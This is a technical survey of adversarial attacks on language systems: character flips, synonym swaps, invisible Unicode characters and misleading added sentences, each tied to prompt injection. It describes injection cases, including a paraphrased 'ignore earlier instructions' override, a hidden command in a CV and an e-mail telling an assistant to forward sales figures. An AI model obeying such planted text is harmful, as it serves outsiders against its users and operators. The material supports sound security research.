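# Adversarial attacks on language systems before instruction-following models, and their relation to prompt injection

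## The systems that were attacked and what an attacker could want

An adversarial attack on a language system is text written or altered to make a program give a wrong or unwanted output. Researchers began publishing such attacks on neural networks around 2016, a few years after the first ones on image recognition. By 2022 they had made sentiment classifiers, question-answering systems, translation systems and chatbots fail. Prompt injection, a related attack in which text from an outsider takes over a model that follows written instructions, became public that year. How far the older work anticipated prompt injection depends on how much control each attack gave the attacker, and the kind of system under attack limits that control.

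### Four kinds of system

A text classifier assigns its input one label from a short fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, toxic or harmless for a comment, or spam or legitimate for an e-mail. It computes a probability for every label and outputs the most probable one, so an attack can at most change which label on the list it outputs.

A reading-comprehension model takes a paragraph and a question about it, and answers by copying a stretch of the paragraph, called the answer span. It scores each position in the paragraph separately as the start and as the end of the answer, then outputs the span with the best combined score. Because the model can only copy, an attacker who wants a particular false answer has to get that answer into the paragraph.

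Translation programs and the neural chatbots of the late 2010s mostly used sequence-to-sequence models. In these models, an encoder turns the input sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the output one word or word piece at a time. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary, given the input and what it has already written. The output can be any sentence, but training determines the task. A model trained only on pairs of English and French sentences to translate from English translates whatever it receives, including an English sentence asking it to stop.

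A plain language model, such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues a text by computing a probability for each possible next unit, adding one of the likely candidates and repeating. A list of questions and answers tends to continue with another answer, so users could get such a model to perform simple tasks by writing a suitable opening. Developers later trained language models further on written requests and good responses to them. This produced instruction-following models, which carry out tasks described in their input text. That same text also contains the material for the task.

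### Why an attacker cannot nudge a word

Before any of these models can process text, software splits it into tokens. A token is a character, a word or a piece of a word, and a vocabulary of word pieces typically holds tens of thousands of them. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that represents the token in all later calculations.

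Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. For a classifier, the loss is usually L = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The gradient of the loss is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each number in the calculation changed slightly. A developer uses it to adjust the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the loss goes down. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input so that the loss goes up.

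With images this takes very little work. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a well-known method in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the fast gradient sign method, which needs only a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values and ε is a small number. Every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker, in whichever direction raises the loss. Nobody looking at the picture notices any one of these changes, but an image has many thousands of pixels and the effects add up. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) lists this accumulation as one of several competing explanations for why such attacks succeed, none of which is generally accepted.

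Text has a gradient too, since the attacker can compute how the loss responds to each number in an embedding. But adding a small amount to the embedding of "good" produces a list of numbers that belongs to no token, so nobody can type it. The attacker has to replace the whole token with another, whose embedding may be far away, and a gradient is reliable only for small steps. Trying every possibility is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion different three-token phrases. Attackers therefore need some form of discrete search, meaning optimisation over token sequences. Much of the technical progress in the field consisted of reducing the computation this search requires to a practical level.

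NIST also names a second difficulty, that an altered text has to preserve the original's meaning. Readers notice a changed word at once, and inserting a single "not" can reverse the correct label, so that a model is right to change its answer. The standard definition of an attack, which Huq and Pervin repeat, comes from work on images and fits sentences badly. It requires a perturbation δ, smaller than some threshold, such that F(x + δ) ≠ y, where F is the classifier and y the correct label. There is no obvious way to add δ to a sentence, and no agreed measure of its size. Their survey therefore sorts attacks by the unit that the attacker edits: characters, words or whole sentences. An attacker who adds a whole sentence is usually not trying to hide the change from a careful reader and only needs the model to react to it.

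### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients. This is a strong assumption for a commercial service, whose owner keeps the parameters private. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks anyway is to test a system against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. How hard this is depends on what the outputs contain. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can change one word, see whether the probability of the correct label drops, and keep the changes that lower it. If the service returns only the final label, the attacker can't tell a change that nearly works from one that does nothing.

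An attacker without white-box access to the target can train or download a substitute model, build the attack there with full white-box access, and send the finished text to the target. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on. According to NIST, this often works because different models learn partly overlapping boundaries between labels, so an input on the wrong side of a boundary in one model has a fair chance of being on the wrong side in another. The odds depend on the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity, so a success rate measured on the substitute is not by itself evidence of how well the attack will work on the target.

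### Three degrees of control

An attacker's weakest goal is to make the model produce any wrong output. An attack with this goal is called untargeted, and it succeeds when F(x′) ≠ y, where F is the model, x′ is the altered input, and y is the correct output.

Making the model give a chosen output is harder than making it give any wrong one. A targeted attack succeeds only if F(x′) = y*, where the attacker chose y* beforehand. For a classifier with two labels, the two goals are the same, because a negative review that the model misclassifies must come out as positive. A high success rate against a sentiment classifier of this kind therefore shows little about how precisely an attacker could steer a model. For a translator, a targeted attack is much harder, because countless outputs are wrong but an attacker who wants one particular sentence has to make the model produce every word of it.

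Making the model do a chosen task goes beyond both, because the attacker then controls how the model turns inputs into outputs. An attacker who forces a chosen output already knows what it will be and usually has to search again for the next one, whereas an attacker who imposes a task can get outputs they could not have written themselves, such as a summary of a document they have never seen. The closest precedent before 2022 was adversarial reprogramming, which makes a fixed model perform a different task by changing only its inputs, while prompt injection can impose a task with a sentence of plain English.

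Attacks also differ in how many inputs they work on. Most alter one text and do not work on others, but a universal trigger is a fixed token sequence that produces the attacker's chosen output when added to almost any input. The idea came from image recognition, where, as NIST recounts, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built single perturbations that made a classifier err on most pictures. Finding a universal trigger may take white-box access and a long search, but anyone can then add it to an input. The trigger forces a chosen output but does not give the system a new task.

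Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended. Because attackers' goals differ so much, a 90 per cent success rate at causing errors is not comparable to a 90 per cent success rate at making the model produce a sentence the attacker chose.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an instruction-following model obeys as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. The software developer Simon Willison reused a short example in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025). A developer builds a translation application by writing "Translate the following into French" and adding whatever the user types. A user types a request to ignore the earlier instructions and tell a poem like a pirate instead. The correct output would be that request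 in French, but there is a good chance that the model writes the poem.

In the user's text, the words about disregarding earlier instructions are meant to make the model comply. The request for a pirate poem is the payload, the part of an attack text where the attacker states what they want. The user did not search over tokens and needed neither the model's parameters nor any knowledge of machine learning.

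Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a much older attack on web applications. Willison (2022) compared the two in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's entry, such as a user name, into a database command, and the visitor types a user name that contains a command of its own. Programmers prevent this by passing the command and the entry to the database separately, so that the database never executes the entry. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison misleads security staff because a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

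He also gives a clear example of indirect prompt injection, where the attacker puts text in material that the model reads for someone else. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, distinguishes this from prompt injection, which requires a program that joins trusted and untrusted text. A user who gets a dangerous recipe by wrapping the request in a sentimental story has jailbroken the model. A stranger who sends an e-mail telling someone's AI assistant to forward the latest sales figures has attempted prompt injection. Forwarding e-mail is a normal part of the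 assistant's work, and the problem with this request is who made it, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent the attack.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Some developers put their safety rules in the instructions that precede the user's text, so a prompt injection that overrides those instructions is also a jailbreak. People also use the term "prompt injection" loosely. Willison found that people unfamiliar with SQL injection took his term to mean putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which describes a jailbreak, and published work on "prompt injection" is sometimes only about jailbreaks.

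### Timeline

- 2004: Dalvi and colleagues showed that spammers could evade the simple statistical filters then in use, one of the early cases that NIST records.
- 2013: Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to construct adversarial examples.
- 2016: Papernot and colleagues attacked a neural text classifier, the first such attack on text by the reckoning of Huq and Pervin.
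- 2017: Jia and Liang misled reading-comprehension models by adding sentences to the paragraph.
- 2018: Ebrahimi and colleagues pushed chosen words into the output of a translation model. In the same year researchers first demonstrated adversarial reprogramming, on image classifiers.
- 2019: *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* introduced fixed phrases that work on almost any input. Willison later pointed his readers to it in the post that popularised the term prompt injection.
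- May 2022: The company Preamble privately reported the weakness in OpenAI's model GPT-3 to OpenAI on 3 May, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Ten days later a Twitter user wrote of "a prompt-injection attack", which Willison (2025) credits as the first use of the term.
- September 2022: Riley Goodside posted working examples against GPT-3, Willison independently gave the attack the same name on 12 September, and Preamble made its report public on 22 September.

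## Changing characters and words in a single text

The simplest attacks take one text that a classifier labels correctly and edit it until the classifier's label changes. A person reading the edited text should still give it the original label, and ideally should not notice the changes. Researchers first did this by changing letters, then by swapping words, and later by adding invisible characters.

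### HotFlip and the price of finding a good edit

An attacker who tried every replacement of a single character in a 200-character text, written in an alphabet of 70, would have to run the classifier 13,800 times. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect of all these replacements from a single gradient. The method is a white-box attack, designed mainly for classifiers that read text one character at a time.

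A character-level classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1, and the rest are 0. If the alphabet consisted of a, b and c, the letter a would be (1, 0, 0) and b would be (0, 1, 0). The model multiplies this vector by a matrix to get an embedding, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry in the vector.

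Replacing a with b, which the paper calls a flip, subtracts 1 from the first place and adds 1 to the second. The flip is therefore itself a vector, v = (−1, 1, 0), with zeros for every other position in the text. For small steps, the change in the loss is approximately the gradient multiplied by the step:

L(x + v) − L(x) ≈ ∇ₓL · v = ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

All the other partial derivatives drop out because v is zero there. Suppose that at some position the derivatives are 0.2 for a, the current letter, 1.1 for b and −0.4 for c. Changing a to b should add 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9 to the loss. Changing a to c should change it by −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, which would make the classifier more confident in the correct label. One forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give the derivatives for every character at every position, and the attacker picks the flip with the largest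 difference.

Inserting a letter pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of flips and adds up their estimates. It treats a deletion the same way, except that the letters move left. The method divides the total by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, because otherwise an edit could score well just by involving many flips.

These figures are only estimates, because a flip changes two entries by a full unit, which is a large step. One flip is also often not enough. HotFlip therefore uses beam search to find a set of edits. At each step it computes a new gradient for each version of the text it has kept, extends these versions with further flips, and keeps the b most promising results. A greedy search keeps only one version, so it can get stuck with a first flip that combines badly with later ones.

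For r rounds of edits, beam search with width b needs O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the true loss of every possible change would take O(brL|V|) forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. In the example above, with b and r both 10, beam search needs roughly 100 passes in each direction, while measuring every change would take roughly 1.4 million forward passes. Later searches for universal triggers, and for strings that attack chat models, start from the same gradient estimate of how each change affects the loss.

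Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on AG's News, a collection of short news items in four categories. The attacker could change up to 10 per cent of the characters but could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. In an item about the centenary of Soweto, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the classifier's label from World, with 57 per cent confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95 per cent. When the team counted only errors the classifier made with a confidence of at least 0.9, the attack still succeeded on more than 90 per cent of items. At the easier threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18 per cent of the characters on average.

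The edits hardly affected people's accuracy. Crowd workers sorted 600 items into the four categories. Half the items had been altered so that the classifier got them wrong. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49 per cent on the clean items and 85.71 per cent on the altered ones. A character-based model is more fragile because it computes a representation for any string, including non-words. After one flip turned "local" into "loral", the model's representation was closer to those of "moral" and "coral" than to that of "local".

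The same formula works on a classifier that reads whole words, if each position in the one-hot vector stands for a word. But the flip with the highest estimate may well be "good" to "bad", which reverses the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. They also ruled out swaps involving function words such as "the" and swaps between forms of the same word.

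Under these rules, the attack on a film-review classifier produced only 41 examples with one or two swaps, 2 per cent of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. The rules leave few possible replacements for each word, and a replacement whose embedding is close to the original's usually affects the classifier similarly. Some successful swaps put a stronger positive word into a hostile review. One changed "good" to "terrific" in a remark that the film's title suited its obscurity.

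### Word substitution without access to the model

Attacks on words needed a new definition of success to replace the size limit borrowed from images. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, stated it as two conditions:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

The altered text must change the output of the classifier F while its similarity score with the original text stays above a threshold ε. In practice another program computes that score, so a text whose meaning has changed can still pass if the program scores it too high.

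Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly recombines the better ones:

1. Pick a word at random, and find its eight nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Discard any that are too distant.
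2. Use a language model to keep the four neighbours that best fit the surrounding words.
3. Try each of these in the classifier, and keep the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.
4. Repeat this from the original text to get a population of 60 altered versions.
5. If the best version already gets the wrong label, stop. Otherwise keep it and fill the next generation with "children". Each child takes its words at random from two parents, chosen more often the closer they are to success, and then undergoes one more swap.

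The search ended in failure after 20 generations, or if it had to change more than about a fifth of the text. On film reviews it succeeded 97 per cent of the time and changed 14.7 per cent of the words on average. Applying one swap after another, with no population, succeeded 52 per cent of the time. In one negative review, the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" throughout and "kids" with "youngsters", and the classifier labelled the result positive. The attack succeeded less often, 70 per cent of the time, on textual entailment, where a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The editable sentences averaged nine words, so there was less to change.

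Jin and colleagues' attack, TextFooler, needs far fewer queries because it first finds out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label Y falls:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

An extra term raises a word's score if deleting that word alone changes the label. TextFooler then goes through the words from most to least important. For each word, it collects up to 50 synonyms and drops those that are a different part of speech or make the sentence too dissimilar from the original according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors. The attack ends if one of the remaining synonyms changes the label. Otherwise, TextFooler uses the synonym that most reduces the classifier's confidence and goes on to the next word.

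The main target was BERT, a Google language model that developers commonly adapted into classifiers. On long film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent by changing 6.1 per cent of the words, using an average of 1,134 queries per review. On single-sentence reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent. When the attack chose which words to change at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 per cent. The altered reviews transferred poorly to other models. BERT correctly labelled 87.9 per cent of the long reviews that had fooled an older type of network, so an attacker who could not query the target could not have relied on attacks developed on a substitute model.

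*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that needs only the classifier's label, not its confidence scores. The attack first replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores the original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong, and improves the remaining substitutions with a genetic search. It starts from a text that already fools the classifier because an attacker who sees only the label can't tell how close a failed attempt came. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) again applied genetic search to a black-box classifier.

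### How often the swaps changed the meaning

Both teams had asked people to check their examples. Volunteers gave Alzantot and colleagues' altered reviews the original label 92.3 per cent of the time, and Jin and colleagues reported 92 per cent on short reviews. This test is lenient because a review can remain negative while much of its content changes. Both teams also asked whether the original and altered versions were similar, but people may well call two passages similar when only a few words differ.

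Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, reran the two attacks and asked judges more directly whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one supposed success, TextFooler turned a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which was arguably correct for the new wording. Half of TextFooler's texts and 32 per cent of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals, according to a grammar checker.

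The team then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until judges on average agreed, or very nearly agreed, that the meaning had survived, and rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. Its success rate against BERT fell from 85.0 to 13.9 per cent on long film reviews, from 93.2 to 5.3 per cent on Yelp reviews and from 86.6 to 10.6 per cent on short film reviews. Most of the reported vulnerability to synonyms had therefore depended on swaps that were not really synonyms. Under identical rules, the genetic attack succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler, though it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's better published results had come from looser rules.

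Morris and colleagues concluded that classifiers were relatively robust to the synonym attacks of the time when those attacks preserved meaning and grammar. They left open whether careful paraphrases of whole sentences would work better. The similarity programs also raise doubts, because they are models too and an attacker can fool them. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested two of them and found that the Universal Sentence Encoder worked as a constraint but BERTScore was almost useless.

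How strict the rule should be depends on the attacker's goal. As Morris and colleagues point out, someone who downloads a pirated PDF knows the uploader may have altered it to get past a filter, and doesn't mind as long as it is readable. The strict rule matters most when the attacker has to deceive a human reader as well as the model.

### Invisible and look-alike characters

An attacker can avoid the question of meaning if the altered text looks the same as the original. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number for computers to store, had 143,859 characters in 2021. Many look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters a, and some are invisible. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) replaced letters with visually similar ones and found that several language systems performed much worse, while people had little or no trouble reading the result. According to *Fall of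 Giants* (2021), criminals were already using such tricks in late 2018, when the security company Avanan discovered that phishers were putting zero-width characters into web links to get past the filters in Microsoft's Office 365.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, made a systematic study of four kinds of edit:

- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space. The model may treat one as an unknown token, or split the surrounding word into pieces.
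- Look-alike characters, which can turn a familiar word into one that the model has rarely or never seen. When the team replaced a Latin a in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter, Google Translate's Russian output was the word for "father".
- Reorderings. Unicode has control characters for mixing Arabic or Hebrew with left-to-right scripts, and an attacker can use them to display text in a different order from the one in which the computer stores it.
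- Deletions, in which a backspace follows an extra letter. The screen shows neither, but the model receives both. Adding a few such pairs to a short insult lowered a toxicity detector's score from 96.8 to 8.2 per cent.

Reordering characters can give an attacker some control over the content of an output. In one example, the screen shows a request to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits are 4321, so the French translation names account 4321. The translator correctly translates the text it receives, but someone who checked the English on screen would have no reason to expect a different number.

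Boucher and colleagues used differential evolution, a relative of the genetic search, to decide where to place the edits, and needed only the model's outputs. They tried to make a textual entailment classifier produce each of its three labels in turn, and succeeded up to 80.0 per cent of the time with five edits. (Unedited text would score about 33 per cent, because one of the three labels is already correct.) When they could see only the label the classifier chose, the figure was 79.6 per cent. Invisible characters had no effect on some models, probably because the software that splits text into tokens discarded them. The other three kinds of edit worked on every model in the study.

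What people see can still differ from what a model receives. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) sent messages with invisible and look-alike characters over SMS and its successor RCS, and found that they arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) made the same four kinds of edit to source code that GPT models had to interpret. In David C's example of indirect prompt injection, a candidate also relies on this difference by hiding a line in a CV, although the line is an ordinary sentence.

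### Defences and their limits

Boucher and colleagues proposed turning the input into an image and reading it back with optical character recognition, so that the model receives only what a person would see. This stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack on their translation model, and most look-alike attacks. It also lowered the model's normal score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 6.2 per cent, because the recognition software sometimes misread unaltered text. Stripping out invisible characters and backspaces is simpler. Look-alikes are harder to remove, because a developer would need a table that maps every unusual character in Unicode to its common equivalent.

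A spelling corrector is the obvious remedy for visible misspellings. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) places a word recogniser in front of a BERT sentiment classifier. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between, and predicts the intended word from these and the context. Without this defence, a single well-chosen edit inside one word of a sentence reduced the classifier's accuracy from 90.3 to 45.8 per cent, and two edits reduced it to 24.6 per cent. With the recogniser, accuracy was 75.0 per cent after one edit and 68.0 per cent after two.

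The most accurate spelling corrector did not give the best protection. One version passed unfamiliar words to a second recogniser trained on more text, and got 6.9 per cent of words wrong. Another replaced unfamiliar words with the neutral word "a" and got 10.6 per cent wrong, but BERT's accuracy under attack was higher with it, at 75.0 per cent against 73.0. Replacing many different misspellings with the same word leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to try. However, this method also replaced some correctly spelled names, which lowered accuracy on unaltered text by five percentage points in a test of paraphrase detection. No spelling corrector stops a synonym attack, because the substituted words are spelled correctly.

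Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. HotFlip is fast enough to generate these texts during training. On AG's News, adversarial training with HotFlip reduced the attack success rate from 98.16 to 69.32 per cent and slightly improved accuracy on clean items. Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed the remaining failures to the weaker attack used in training, which made all its flips after computing one gradient, while the attack used in testing ran the full beam search.

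Training on altered text did little to protect models against word swaps. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the training set, and the resulting model classified those almost perfectly but was no more robust to new ones. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under attack on short reviews from 11.5 to only 18.7 per cent, and Morris and colleagues found no significant gain on the same dataset. The gains were small largely because training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible variants. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that replacing words with listed synonyms gives the median film review 10³¹ versions.

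Jia and colleagues considered making a model treat all near-synonyms as one word, but chains of near-synonyms link words with opposite meanings, and 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would have merged into a single group that contained both "good" and "bad". They instead used a method called interval bound propagation to calculate an upper bound on the loss that any permitted combination of swaps could cause. For each word, the method takes the embeddings of all its permitted substitutes and records the lowest and highest value in each position. If the first number in three such embeddings is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the first interval is [0.3, 0.5]. The method then calculates the lowest and highest values that each later step of the model could produce from these intervals, ending with the bound on the loss. If the label is still correct in that worst case, no permitted combination of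 swaps can change it.

Jia and colleagues trained a network to keep this bound low. For 74.2 per cent of test reviews, the network was provably correct on every permitted variant. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for a normally trained network and 35.2 per cent for one trained on random swaps. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 per cent. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same kind of bound to character substitutions.

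The intervals widen with every layer of a network, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found them too wide to be useful on BERT. In the same comparison, a rival method, SAFER, gained some robustness but reduced accuracy on unaltered text from 96 to 82 per cent. The paper's own method certified 76.45 per cent of long film reviews, again only against word substitutions. These certificates hold only for the swaps on the developer's list. Jia and colleagues' guarantee does not cover inserted words, so it does not protect against an attacker who adds a sentence without changing the original text.

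## Adding misleading sentences to a document the model reads

An attacker who can edit a web page can add text for a question-answering program to read, even without controlling the questions people ask about the page. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested the effect of adding one sentence to the end of a paragraph while leaving the question and the original text unchanged. They took their examples from SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs.

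Jia and Liang gave a model called BiDAF a paragraph in which John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When they asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, BiDAF answered correctly. They then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, and BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

The new sentence is about a different person, number and event, so the correct answer is still John Elway. Character edits and synonym swaps work because a model's output changes even though the meaning of the text doesn't. BiDAF made the opposite mistake, which Jia and Liang call overstability. It took its answer from the new sentence because that sentence shared words with the question.

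### How AddSent writes the sentence

AddSent, the main attack in the paper, builds the misleading sentence from the question in four steps. Jia and Liang illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Alter the question, so that a statement answering the new version can't answer the old one. AddSent replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with the word whose embedding is nearest. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
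2. Invent a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as person names and dates, and chose one fake answer for each. Here the software recognises the real answer only as a proper noun, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
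4. Have people correct it. Five crowd workers each edit the sentence, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer.

This leaves up to five sentences. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks one of them at random, so the attacker needs no access to the model.

### AddAny, a search over word sequences

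AddAny searches for any ten words that make the model answer incorrectly, whether or not they are grammatical. It starts with ten words drawn at random from the 1,000 most frequent in English. It then goes through the ten positions in random order, trying 20 random common words and every word in the question at each one.

To compare candidates, AddAny uses the F1 score, which measures how well the model's answer overlaps with the correct one:

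F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the words in the model's answer that are correct, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model answers "quarterback John Elway", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8, usually written as 80.

At each position, AddAny keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1, which is the average F1 of all possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns 0.7 to the correct answer and 0.3 to an answer that shares no words with it, the expected F1 is 70. A new word that changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the expected F1 to 60, although the model still gives the correct answer.

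The search therefore needs the model's probabilities and many queries. For a ten-word question, one pass over the ten positions takes about 300 queries. AddAny makes up to six passes, and if the first three fail, it adds four more random starting sequences. Jia and Liang also ran AddCommon, which is the same search but doesn't try words from the question.

### Results on models and on people

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on four models, two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, and tested them on 1,000 questions.

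| Attack | Text added to the paragraph | What the attacker needs from the model | Average F1 of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nothing | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, picked at random | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most damaging of up to five approved sentences | Its answers | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Its probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten common words or words from the question | Its probabilities | 6.7 |

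They then ran AddSent on twelve more published models. Across all sixteen, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the most robust model scored 46.6.

When AddSent turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the four models took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6 per cent of the time. An attacker who wanted a particular false answer would therefore have had a good chance of getting it by writing it into the sentence. The attacker's control over the answer would not have been exact, and the experiment counted any wrong answer as a model failure. When the question was how Kenya curbs corruption and the added sentence said that Tanzania was curbing it, the model answered "corruption". BiDAF also sometimes returned very long answers, because the added sentence moved the end of the answer span but not the start.

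The models did better when the paragraph repeated part of the question word for word. They also did better on short questions, where changing one word may leave the added sentence with almost no words in common with the question.

AddSent's sentences transferred well between models. Sentences chosen to fool the single version of BiDAF reduced the single Match-LSTM's score to 32.7, lower than its 39.0 on randomly picked sentences. AddAny's word sequences transferred much less. The sequences that reduced the single Match-LSTM's score to 7.6 left the other three models with scores between 54.1 and 60.9, so an attacker without access to the target model would have done better with a grammatical sentence.

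For the human check, three crowd workers answered each question and the majority answer counted. Their F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 79.5 on AddSent, a drop of 13.1 points. The drop overstates how often the added sentences misled people, because AddSent counts only the worst result from up to five versions of the paragraph, and people make occasional mistakes on any text. If each group of three got 5 per cent of questions wrong through carelessness alone, about 23 per cent of questions (1 − 0.95⁵) would have a wrong answer from at least one of five groups.

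With AddOneSent, people see only one version, and their F1 fell by just 3.4 points, to 89.2, while the sixteen models lost about 29 points. Even with AddSent, people took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3 per cent of the questions they got wrong only after the sentence was added. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled BiDAF and found one that contradicted the correct answer, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

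### Training on the added sentences

Jia and Liang tried the obvious remedy of training a model, BiDAF, on paragraphs containing such sentences. They left out the crowd workers' corrections to save money. The retrained model scored 70.4 on AddSent, compared with 34.8 for a model trained only on the original data, and lost less than a point on unaltered paragraphs.

They then moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" where AddSent had used "Jeff Dean". The retrained model's score fell to 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of the model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers.

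Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation on a stronger model. After training on AddSent, it scored 79.6 when the misleading sentence came last and 52.0 when it came first. They then trained it on sentences inserted at random positions, with fake answers drawn from the whole dataset, and it scored between 76.0 and 77.5 on every version of the attack. Varying the position mattered most, since a model trained with random positions but AddSent's fixed fake answers still scored 73.7 on Jia and Liang's changed format. All these tests used sentences built by AddSent's method, so they don't measure protection against AddAny.

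*Power in Numbers*, a 2024 replication, again found that training with one added sentence per paragraph did not generalise well. Training with several added sentences gave better results. Detectors for prompt injection have the same problem. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise documents that contained planted commands. Detectors trained on commands only at the beginning or only at the end of a document did much worse when the command was elsewhere.

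Misleading passages also remain a problem for much larger models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), adding four fake paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 score by 14 points. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested models on eleven benchmarks, adding passages that resembled the question but did not help answer it. The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 48.0.

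### A false answer compared with a command

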